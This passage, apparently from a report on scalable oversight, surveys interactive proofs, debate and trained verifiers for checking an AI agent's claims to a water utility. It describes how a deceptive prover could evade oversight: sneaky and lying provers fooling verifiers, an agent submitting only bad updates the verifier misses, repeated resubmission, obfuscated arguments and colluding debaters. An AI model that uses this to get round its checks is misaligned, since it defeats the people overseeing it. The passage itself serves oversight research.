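This makes it possible to check some universal claims. Logic translates into arithmetic by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Suppose the tank's controller closes the valve if the reading is high (h = 1) or an operator presses the manual stop (m = 1). The rule is violated when the reading is high and the valve stays open, which translates to h(1 − h)(1 − m). This polynomial is 1 for inputs that violate the rule and 0 for all others, so its sum over all inputs is the number of violations. "No input violates the rule" becomes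 the claim that this sum is 0.

A verifier could check a formula with two inputs directly, but the same translation works for a formula with 100 yes/no inputs that appear 10,000 times in all. The prime p has to be larger than 2<sup>100</sup>, since otherwise the number of violations could be a multiple of p and be mistaken for 0. If even one of the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of inputs breaks the rule, the verifier accepts with probability at most 10,000/p, which is less than 10<sup>−26</sup>. The verifier does roughly 100,000 additions and multiplications. For claims of this kind, a step-by-step refutation may be exponentially long, but the verifier doesn't need one.

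The same method could in principle cover the tank's sensor. If the sensor gives one reading from 0 to 100 each minute, an hour of readings can be encoded as 420 yes/no inputs. A verifier could therefore check a claim about all 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences of readings in 420 rounds, plus one round for each intermediate yes/no value that the control program computes.

### The prover's bill

The prover has to do far more work than the verifier. To write its first message about the formula with 100 inputs, an honest prover generally has to add up 2<sup>99</sup> values. A machine that evaluated the formula 10<sup>18</sup> times a second would need about 20,000 years. Some formulas have shortcuts, but no known method works for all of them. An AI agent can be much more capable than the engineer and still be unable to do this computation, which leaves the claim unproved even if it is true.

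Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this in 2008 in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*. In a *doubly-efficient* proof, the prover runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the computation, and the verifier does much less work than running the computation would take. Their protocol arranges the computation as a stack of layers, in which the values in each layer depend only on the layer below. The prover first claims a value for the output. Sum-check then turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, and the verifier repeats this until it reaches the input, which it can read for itself.

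For example, a pressure simulation might take a billion operations, arranged in 100 layers of ten million. Each layer needs about 48 rounds, two for each of the 24 binary digits used to number its operations. The verifier therefore takes part in about 4,800 short rounds instead of repeating a billion operations, provided that the connections between layers follow a regular pattern. The saving disappears if the operations have to happen one after another, because each would need its own layer. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum later found doubly-efficient proofs for long chains of steps too, provided that the computation uses little memory. UK AISI's Alignment Project supported the paper *How to Avoid Debate: Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs* (2026).

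Doubly-efficient proofs help little with universal claims, however, because they only keep the prover's work in proportion to the computation whose result it reports. If the only known way to establish a claim is to go through 10<sup>30</sup> inputs, the prover still has to go through them. Such a proof could assure the utility that the agent ran the pressure simulation correctly, but it could not rule out a pattern of demand that would burst a pipe, unless the agent had found a way to rule that out without checking every pattern.

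*Cryptographic arguments* save work in a different way, but their guarantee is weaker. In a design that Joe Kilian published in 1992, the prover writes a long proof in a format that spreads any error over many places, so that a few random spot checks are likely to find it. The prover first sends the verifier only a short fingerprint of the text, computed with a hash function. The verifier then asks to see a few random places, and the prover shows that each belongs to the text with that fingerprint. The prover can't rewrite the text to suit the questions unless it can find two texts with the same fingerprint. For an ideal 256-bit hash function, this takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or about ten trillion years at 10<sup>18</sup> attempts a second.

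A prover with unlimited computing power could find two inputs with the same hash and use them to cheat, so an argument is sound only against bounded cheaters. A safety case that relies on one therefore claims that the AI system cannot break the hash function. This is a much better inability claim than most, since cryptographers have attacked the standard hash functions for decades and the claim doesn't depend on a red team drawing out the system's full abilities. But nobody has proved it, and an agent that discovered a weakness could pass false claims undetected. An assessor who doubts the claim can fall back on sum-check, which is sound regardless of what the prover can compute. A company can also use an argument to prove that it ran a given network on a given input, but this doesn't establish that the network's answer was good.

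### Training both sides of the game

All of these protocols use a hand-written verifier for a claim with an exact mathematical form. Many claims in a safety case have no such form. For example, a utility may want to know whether a program meets a specification written in English, or whether a line of reasoning is correct. Since 2021, several groups have tried to train neural networks to verify such claims.

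*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *prover-verifier game*. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes/no question correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to say yes, whatever the correct answer is. As in an interactive proof, the two have a common interest when the correct answer is yes and opposite interests when it is no.

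The order of play matters. If the verifier sees the problem before it settles on a strategy, it can always give that problem's answer and never learn to check anything. If the prover settles on a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that contain no information, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message. Anil and colleagues analysed eight arrangements, and only two guarantee that a stable outcome is a sound and complete protocol. In those two, the verifier commits to its rule before the prover does and before anyone sees the problem. The guarantee assumes that the players are capable of such a protocol and that training finds the stable outcome.

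Anil and colleagues used tiny test problems. In one, the verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in an image of 10 by 10 squares, but could process only part of the image, so it depended on the prover to tell it where to look. They then froze the verifier and attacked it, both by continuing to train the prover and by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, was 1.0 against the stronger prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. A verifier trained alongside a prover that always cooperated scored 0.0 in both tests. Training against an opponent made a large difference in these tests, but the results don't prove that the verifier was sound, and they acknowledge that it may accept false proofs that their attacks failed to find.

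In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI scaled the game up to language models of the GPT-4 family, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round they trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a larger prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over successive rounds the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool.

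The prover-verifier game was mainly meant to make solutions easier for people to check. Training for correct answers alone made solutions hard for people to evaluate under time pressure. The game kept them readable, but the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a drop the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes up this problem. Its baseline gives the sneaky prover the correct answer and instructs it to make the verifier as confident as possible in a wrong one.

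Kirchner and colleagues also found that, as training went on, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. They reasonably interpret both effects as a sign that small verifiers are a good stand-in for humans. The second effect is a problem for a safety case, because the human assessor became easier to deceive even as the trained verifier became harder to deceive. Their definition of soundness is also narrower than the classical one. It covers only adversarial provers from the same model family as the helpful prover, and their experiments covered only a limited set of attacks.

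Hammond and Adam-Day show that the game of Anil and colleagues, in which the prover sends a single message, can reach only NP, the class of claims with plain certificates. Their own protocol, the neural interactive proof, allows many rounds of questions and can in principle reach PSPACE. It can reach an even larger class if the verifier can question two provers separately. They tested the protocols on a toy version of the problem of telling networks apart and on deciding whether code written by a language model meets its specification.

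These results describe what the best possible verifier could do, and a particular training run may not produce that verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish a verifier trained to minimize its *expected* loss from one that minimizes its *worst-case* loss. The first has a high chance of judging a new piece of code correctly, but may still accept some incorrect code. The second has a low chance of being wrong about any piece of code. They would prefer the second for safety-critical systems, but in training they can only calculate the worst loss over a finite set of labelled examples, and a verifier can do well on all of them and still fail on code outside the set.

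### A trained prover with a hand-written verifier

Amit and colleagues train only the prover. Their *self-proving model* gives an answer and then proves to a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. A person can prove that the verifier is sound, so the guarantee holds for every input and every prover, including provers with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the verifier works. Training changes only how often the model proves its answers successfully, which they call *verifiability* and measure as an average over typical inputs.

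Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. The greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and a prover can show this with the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462 and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of that equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21, and the verifier's error rate is therefore zero.

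Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards whenever the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

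In the second row, the model got nearly every answer right but could not prove almost two in five of them. A user who accepted only proven answers would have rejected many correct ones but accepted no wrong ones. When a prover of this kind is weak, completeness falls.

The experiment is modest because its verifier asks no questions, which makes the proof an ordinary certificate, and because a computer can find greatest common divisors without a neural network. Each new ability also needs its own verifier and training, which Amit and colleagues list as a limitation. Their method of rewarding a model whenever a verifier accepts is now common in training large language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This practice alone doesn't make a model self-proving. The soundness guarantee applies to an answer only if the verifier is sound, not merely a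 scoring rule, and runs again when somebody uses the model.

### Off-the-shelf models as verifiers

Two papers from 2026 examine what an interactive proof's back-and-forth achieves without training a pair of models, which is expensive. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026) uses existing language models unchanged. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest, for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer with confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

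On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the team paired Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. The system reported answers to 77 per cent of the questions, and 84.2 per cent of those were right, against 52.2 per cent of the rest, so the verdict clearly helps separate right answers from wrong ones. But asking Sonnet each question eight times and reporting only unanimous answers was simpler and more accurate. It covered 72 per cent of the questions and was right on 91.5 per cent of them, though it took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

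The authors say plainly that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over to their system, and that it assumes an honest prover. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published by the same three researchers in September, break down the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. This is closer to what soundness and completeness measure:

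| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
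| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

In September, Sonnet and Haiku reported 108 of 198 answers on GPQA Diamond and got 93.5 per cent of them right. These figures don't match those in the May paper, so the pair's exact accuracy is uncertain.

On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are harder, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 25 per cent of the right ones. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to the verifier challenging answers it half recognizes and accepting those it can't evaluate. The confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the accepted answers and the rest just includes zero, so it is safer to conclude that the verdicts were uninformative. Either way, the same pair of models gave a useful signal on one set of questions and none on another. Calculating the difference in accuracy requires knowing which answers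 were correct, as the September paper points out, so a weaker assessor without the answers could not see that the signal had disappeared. Sedoc and colleagues' suggestion that its disappearance can warn users, without any answer key, that the questions are too hard for the verifier therefore can't be right as it stands.

The September paper also tested a lying prover. Sonnet received the correct answer and instructions to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1 per cent. When the instructions also said that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance.

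### A proof for a human verifier

In the theoretical part of the September paper, Zhang and colleagues consider what it would take for a person to be the verifier. In their example, an organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The organizer lists everything the schedule must satisfy, say 100 requirements, and in each round checks one at random against the original records. If there is a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each round has at least a 1 per cent chance of picking a failed requirement. If the organizer carries out each check correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, the chance of catching the conflict in a round is at least 0.9 per cent, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most 0.991.

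The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/0.991. Any failed check ends the review, and the organizer accepts the schedule once the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and never gets better than fair odds. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20, so a false claim has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever being accepted, whatever the prover says and whenever the organizer stops. Acceptance takes more than 300 passed checks in a row, which is longer than going through all 100 requirements once.

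Other claims suit the method better. Freivalds' check catches an error in a matrix product half the time. In the paper's example, five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent when the same person recalculates the whole product once. The recalculation would be perfect if the person made no slips, but slips are more likely in long calculations. These figures depend on assumed values for how mentally taxing each task is. Halving the value for the full recalculation lowers its error to 3.4 per cent, which also meets the 5 per cent target.

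The guarantee holds against every prover, but it depends on the 90 per cent figure, which is hard to justify because it must hold in every situation the prover can bring about. Even a truthful prover might present the records in a way that makes a mistake more likely. Zhang and colleagues state that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for such a bound. Their study had no human participants, so nobody has yet measured even an average.

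### Which kind of error rate a safety case can use

The 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of accepting a false claim in sum-check is a bound that holds for any false claim and any prover, and the chance comes only from the verifier's own random draws. Haiku's 6.1 per cent rate of accepting false claims from the lying Sonnet describes only one prover, following one set of instructions, on 198 questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own figures.

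Suppose a trained verifier for the tank accepts 2 per cent of bad updates in testing. About 2 per cent of the agent's bad updates will get through if its mistakes resemble the ones in the tests. But if the agent can work out which bad updates the verifier accepts and submits only those, all of them will get through, and the test results will not change. An agent that knows more than the verifier is well placed to do this. Ordinary training could push it the same way without any intention to deceive, because whatever passes earns the reward.

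A safety case can use a proved soundness bound if the formal claim is the one that matters and the assessor trusts the verifier's code and its random numbers. It can use an averaged error rate only if it also claims that the system does not seek out the verifier's mistakes and that its work in use resembles the test. These are claims about the system's motives and abilities, the kind that restricting the safety case was meant to avoid. Averages are the right measure for completeness, which is how often the verifier accepts good work. A buyer can use the 96 per cent reported by Amit and colleagues to judge how useful the model would be.

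Even a proved bound applies to a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues note that a revised answer starts a new review and that their theorems don't control the error over repeated reviews. If the utility lets the agent resubmit after each rejection, and each review has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim, a bad update could have a 64 per cent chance of being accepted within 20 independent attempts. With sum-check, the chance would be about 2 in a trillion even after a million attempts. An assessor should ask how many attempts the agent gets as well as how small the error is on each one.

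Repeating an interactive proof does not help with a claim that nobody can write as a formula. For example, whether a message would mislead the night operator depends on human judgement. A verifier that has to settle such a claim needs access to that judgement, usually through an oracle, a source of answers it can consult but not inspect.

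## Claims that depend on human judgement

Suppose the utility's AI agent drafts a set of supply contracts with 10,000 clauses in total and claims that the contracts are fair. The utility could write a procedure for deciding this, such as "ask our lawyer whether each clause is fair, then count the answers". Every step is ordinary computation except getting the lawyer's answers. Those steps are oracle calls, in which the procedure submits a question and receives a yes or a no in a single step. A web search can also be an oracle call.

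Sum-check fails on this procedure at its last step, where the verifier evaluates a polynomial at the random numbers it has drawn, such as the 2, 5 and 7 of the earlier example. This is easy if the polynomial comes from a formula, because addition and multiplication work on any number. But suppose part of the formula is the lawyer's verdict, and three yes/no inputs record whether a clause caps liability, allows early exit and fixes the price. The lawyer can judge all eight combinations of 0s and 1s, but can't judge a clause whose inputs are 2, 5 and 7, because no such clause exists. If the lawyer invented answers for such cases, they would almost certainly be inconsistent with one another.

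A proof system *relativizes* if it still works when the prover and the verifier can both consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because if the oracle answers each new question at random and repeats that answer whenever the question recurs, some problems that a computer can solve with limited memory and the oracle's help have no interactive proof.

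UK AISI's alignment team holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, as Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT note in *How to Avoid Debate*. The team's reason is that the verifiers are people. A developer can ask people questions but cannot write their judgement as a formula, let alone evaluate that formula at numbers other than 0 and 1. The requirement to relativize is a rule of thumb for claims that rest on human judgement. A claim with an exact mathematical form can use a hand-written verifier that doesn't consult anyone, like the one for greatest common divisors.

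Plain certificates relativize, meaning they still work when checking a claim requires human judgement. The lawyer could check all 10,000 of the agent's verdicts, but that would take as many of the lawyer's judgements as doing the whole job without the agent. A useful proof would need far fewer.

### When every answer matters

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no method can achieve this for every computation with a single prover. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain that the difficulty comes from computations whose result depends on every oracle answer.

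For example, suppose the agent truthfully says that the number of fair clauses is even, and the verifier asks the lawyer about 459 clauses, 4.59 per cent of the total, before accepting. At least one clause then has no more than a 4.59 per cent chance of being checked. If the lawyer's verdict on that clause were the opposite, the number of fair clauses would be odd and the agent's claim false. But an agent that behaved exactly as before would still convince the verifier unless the verifier happened to ask about that clause, so the false claim would succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

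If a cheating agent changes its answer on one of 10,000 clauses, the verifier would have to ask about 9,900 of them to cut the chance of missing the change to 1 per cent, and about all 10,000 to be certain of catching it. Cryptography does not help, because the agent otherwise does the same work as an honest one.

### Two opposed provers

An opponent who knew which answer was false could point to it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions before a human judge. In the contract example, the agent says whether the number of fair clauses in the first 5,000 is even or odd, and does the same for the other 5,000. If its overall claim is false, at least one of these statements must be too, and the opponent picks a half whose statement is false. The agent splits that half in the same way, and so on until,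 after at most 14 rounds, one clause is left for the lawyer to read.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work when one AI system writes a large software change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the change.

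Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE by judging a debate, a result written DEBATE = PSPACE. The proof is short because the hardest problems in PSPACE already have the form of a game. They ask whether the first of two players taking turns can win however the other replies, where a formula determines the winner from their moves. The debaters play this game, and the judge evaluates the formula once, on the moves they made. Because each move is an actual 0 or 1, the formula can include a question to a person, and the result holds for any oracle.

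The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed that assumption with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which an honest debater with ordinary computing power can always win. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For the software change, the AI systems would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, though the judge would still read very little of it.

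### Flaws that neither side can find

If the argument isn't written out, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arose unplanned in her experiments. Her example was the product of two large secret primes. Suppose this number has 600 digits and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A quick standard test shows the opponent that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors, which run up to about 10<sup>300</sup>, into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If the opponent guesses, the debater splits the chosen range into ten again, so the opponent would have to guess right about 300 times in a row.

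Both debaters know that the argument contains a flaw, but the judge never sees the flaw. The judge can't reject every argument that splits into hard questions, because some true claims can be supported only by arguments of that kind.

In *prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the opponent into an estimator. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains an amount proportional to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same amount. They repeat the process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

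In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be false. It therefore gives each statement a 90 per cent chance of being true and the prover's overall claim no chance. The prover cannot find the false statement any better than the estimator can, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate was off by 10 percentage points. At the next level the error is at most 1 point, and then a tenth of a point. The prover earns almost no reward, even though the estimator did not have to find the factor.

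If an estimator calls a true claim false, it must eventually either contradict its own earlier estimates or present the human judge with a wrong one. An honest prover is rewarded at that point, and because rewards grow at each level, this late gain outweighs its earlier losses.

The estimator can also defeat a sound argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol therefore accepts only *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If a quarter of those favourable studies are flawed, only half of all the studies still support the drug, and the majority is lost. A one in four chance of error in each favourable study could therefore make the conclusion certain to flip,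 so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10, because a one in ten chance of error in each could make it certain that one of them is wrong.

An honest prover with a stable argument of d levels can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. A dishonest prover can expect at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a margin η that the estimator can reduce with more computation. An honest prover may lose if its argument is not stable, but dishonest provers do not benefit from a lack of stability.

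The proved bound on the estimator's work is high. The work grows as 1/η<sup>2</sup>, and η must be smaller than 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> for the two payoffs to differ, so when ρ is 4, each extra level multiplies the work by about 16. Each extra level also multiplies the length of the written-out argument by q, the number of subclaims per claim, so the protocol saves work on long arguments only if q is more than 16. But the bound also contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> when q is 17. These are upper limits, and a trained estimator might need far less work. UK AISI lists removing any of these factors as an open problem. It also asks for a protocol that restores the counterarguments of the original debate without bringing back obfuscation.

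A safety case would face two further limits. First, the bound on a dishonest prover is an average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution, so it resembles the averaged error rates of trained verifiers more than the worst-case bound of sum-check. Second, the theorem guarantees that each prover has some estimator that can hold it to the bound, but if the prover changes, the old estimator may no longer be good enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff, without an answer key. That would be valuable to a weaker assessor, but a prover also earns a high payoff when the estimator is too weak.

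An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and later joined as co-authors. An assessor who relies on a published theorem may be relying on a mistake, as with Kempe's proof.

### One prover and random checks

Chen, Kalai and Xi think debate assumes too much, because it needs two AI models with equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them has to be truthful. They stress that Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves based the method on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting.

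The criticism applies most strongly to the original protocol. Prover-estimator debate does not require the estimator to refute every lie, and it gives the estimator more computing power than the prover. But it still needs an estimator that tries to win. If the utility ran two copies of one model, each might do better by helping the other get its claims past the judge. The payoffs are designed to make the debaters opponents, but an assessor has no simple way to confirm that training had that effect.

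*How to Avoid Debate* uses one prover and escapes the 2025 impossibility result by restricting the computation or the oracle. The first restriction is that the computation be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. In the simplest version, the agent lists all 10,000 clauses with the verdict that the lawyer would give on each, and sends the verifier a short hash of the list. It then uses a Kilian-style cryptographic argument to prove that it knows a list with this hash from which the utility's procedure reaches the claimed conclusion. The verifier picks random entries, which the agent reveals and shows to match the hash. The lawyer judges the same clauses, and the verifier rejects the claim if any of the lawyer's verdicts differs from the agent's.

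Suppose the conclusion holds even if 1 per cent of the verdicts are wrong. If the agent has falsified 1 per cent or fewer, the conclusion is still correct. If it has falsified more, each check has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting a false verdict, so the probability that 459 checks all miss is below 0.99<sup>459</sup>, which is just under 1 per cent. The lawyer therefore exposes such an agent about 99 per cent of the time after reading fewer than one clause in twenty. The same 459 checks would be enough for a million clauses. A conclusion that holds with 10 per cent of the verdicts wrong needs 44 checks, and one that holds with only 0.1 per cent wrong needs about 4,600. Chen, Kalai and Xi use 2/ε checks, or 200 at 1 per cent, which miss a cheating agent at most 13.5 per cent of the time and which the verifier can repeat.

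The other protocols for robust computations drop the cryptography, so they hold against provers with unlimited computing power. They use a kind of proof in which the verifier reads only a few places in a long text and rejects any text that is far from meeting the condition. Here the agent supplies those places, and it might substitute an easier question for the one the procedure would have asked. If all the questions are fixed in advance, a doubly-efficient proof rules this out. Cheating is harder to prevent when later questions depend on earlier answers, such as asking about indemnities only if the price clause is unfair, because the agent could switch between several nearly correct lists of answers. To prevent this, the agent has to send a checksum for each stage at the start, designed so that no two nearly correct lists have the same checksum.

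The results below omit constants and slowly growing factors. D is the number of layers in the computation, and d is the number of stages of questions.

| What the method requires | Can later questions depend on earlier answers? | Holds against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | No | Any prover | 1/ε | D |
| Robust computation | Yes | Any prover | d/ε | dD |
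| Robust computation | Yes | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | A fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle | Yes | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | Very few |

The protocol in the last row requires that a low-degree polynomial describe the oracle's answers, but it doesn't require robustness. The agent commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, learns the value of both polynomials there, and asks the oracle one question to check whether the two values match. If any answer is false, the values match at only a tiny fraction of points.

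The random point almost never corresponds to a real question, so the oracle must also be able to answer at meaningless points. The lawyer cannot do this, for the same reason that sum-check failed. A database can serve as the oracle because a standard method turns any table of 0s and 1s into a low-degree polynomial, but somebody the verifier trusts has to calculate the polynomial's value at the random point, which generally means reading the whole database. The utility could also train a network to predict the lawyer's verdicts and apply the older protocols to the network, but those protocols would not show whether the lawyer would agree with the network.

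### Trying the conditions on contracts and messages

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement where people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes would overturn doesn't mean much. That is reasonable for a conclusion such as "most of these clauses are fair". However, their leading example is an AI model that writes a long legal contract, for which they say somebody must verify that *every* passage is correct. That conclusion is not robust, because one clause that leaves the utility with unlimited liability can ruin the contract, and 459 random checks would miss it more than 95 per cent of the time.

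Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This protects against scattered mistakes but not against a prover that concentrates its lies. If five lawyers judge each of 10,000 clauses, the agent can turn one clause from unfair to fair by falsifying three of the 50,000 verdicts, or 0.006 per cent. With a hundred lawyers per clause, the share would still be about 0.005 per cent. They leave open how to make the idea precise.

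The utility can sometimes gain robustness by claiming less. Suppose it wants to show that no more than 5 per cent of the last 10,000 messages from the agent to staff were misleading. If the true figure were 5.01 per cent, the agent could hide it by changing one verdict. The utility can guard against this by requiring that the agent's list show no more than 4 per cent. If 1 per cent or fewer of the verdicts are false, the true figure is at most 5 per cent, and if more are false, 459 checks will probably reveal this. The drawback is that an honest agent whose true figure is 4.5 per cent cannot prove that it is within the 5 per cent limit.

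The verifier can also reject an honest prover's true claim. The agent has to predict the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 messages, because there is no saving if the judge has to supply them first. If 0.5 per cent of its predictions are honest mistakes, all 459 checks match only about one time in ten, so the verifier usually rejects the claim. The same can happen if the judge answers the same question differently on different days, since the theory treats an oracle as a fixed function. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks.

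The claim that *none* of the 10,000 messages misled anyone shows where debate has the advantage:

| Method | What it relies on | "At most 5 per cent misled" | "None misled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original or doubly-efficient debate | An opponent that can predict the judge and wants to win | A few judgements | One judgement |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument and an estimator trained against this prover | Possible, at a high proved cost | No proved saving |
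| One prover, robust computation | A margin, and accurate predictions by the prover | 459 judgements | Nearly 10,000 judgements |
| One prover, low-degree oracle | Answers at meaningless points | Unavailable with human judges | Unavailable with human judges |

Debate works well for the last claim because a person can judge each message directly. The critic only needs to find one misleading message and show it to the judge, and no flaw is hidden in a chain of hard subclaims. Debate with a capable and motivated critic is the better choice for safety claims of this kind, while random checks suit claims about proportions. Neither claim covers messages that the agent has not yet sent, so the utility would have to check each of those before it goes out.

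Both approaches also assume that people can specify how a claim should be checked. Chen, Kalai and Xi note that their verifier must have a description of the computation, so somebody must already have written down which questions settle the matter and how to combine the answers. They list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem. Debate is somewhat more flexible, because the prover chooses the argument, but people still have to specify what would count as a valid one. The utility can write "judge each message and count", but it has no comparable procedure for checking that the agent's overall plan for the reservoir is safe.

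### When the judges share an error

All of these theorems concern whether the prover has reported the oracle's answers faithfully, so they hold even if the oracle is wrong. If the lawyer consistently misreads a certain kind of indemnity clause as harmless, an honest agent will report those clauses as fair, all 459 checks will match, and the verifier will accept a false conclusion. In a debate, an opponent that pointed to one of those clauses would lose.

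The share of errors that a robust conclusion can tolerate has to cover both the judges' mistakes and the prover's lies. Suppose each of five judges is wrong about 10 per cent of messages. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent margin just covers this if the prover tells no lies. If all five are wrong about the same messages, because they had the same training or the wording is confusing, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time and adding more judges of the same kind won't help.

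The rate of shared error also depends on the agent, because the agent writes the messages. As with a trained verifier, rewarding the agent whenever the judges approve will favour the kind of message they wrongly approve. Debate has an advantage over random checks, because an opponent can try to break a question into smaller ones that the judge answers more reliably. This fails if the judge makes the same mistake on the smaller questions.

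UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes "good human input" one of the conditions for its argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI safety research will often fail to meet this condition. Much of that research consists of tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so the results will contain undetected errors even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. The paper adds that people or AI systems could combine correct results into an overconfident overall assessment. In the protocols, that would be a mistake in the procedure for combining answers, which the prover would follow faithfully.

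An assessor can therefore accept the narrower claim that these judges would have reached the same conclusion if they had answered every question. Showing that the judges are right requires evidence from outside the protocol. The utility could run drills in which night operators act on a sample of the agent's messages, then compare the operators' actions with the judges' predictions. If operators closed the wrong valve after reading messages that every judge had approved, the utility would have found a shared error that no number of random checks could reveal.

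## Software that carries a machine-checked proof

The claim that a program closes a valve at a reading of 90 has an exact mathematical form, and a computer can check a proof of it line by line. Software is therefore the area where a weaker assessor can rely most on restricted claims today. An AI system writes a program and a proof that the program has a stated property, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof.

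### From policy to check

George Necula developed this arrangement in the 1990s, under the name *proof-carrying code*, so that people could safely run programs from strangers. It has four steps, which the water utility could follow for every update from its agent.

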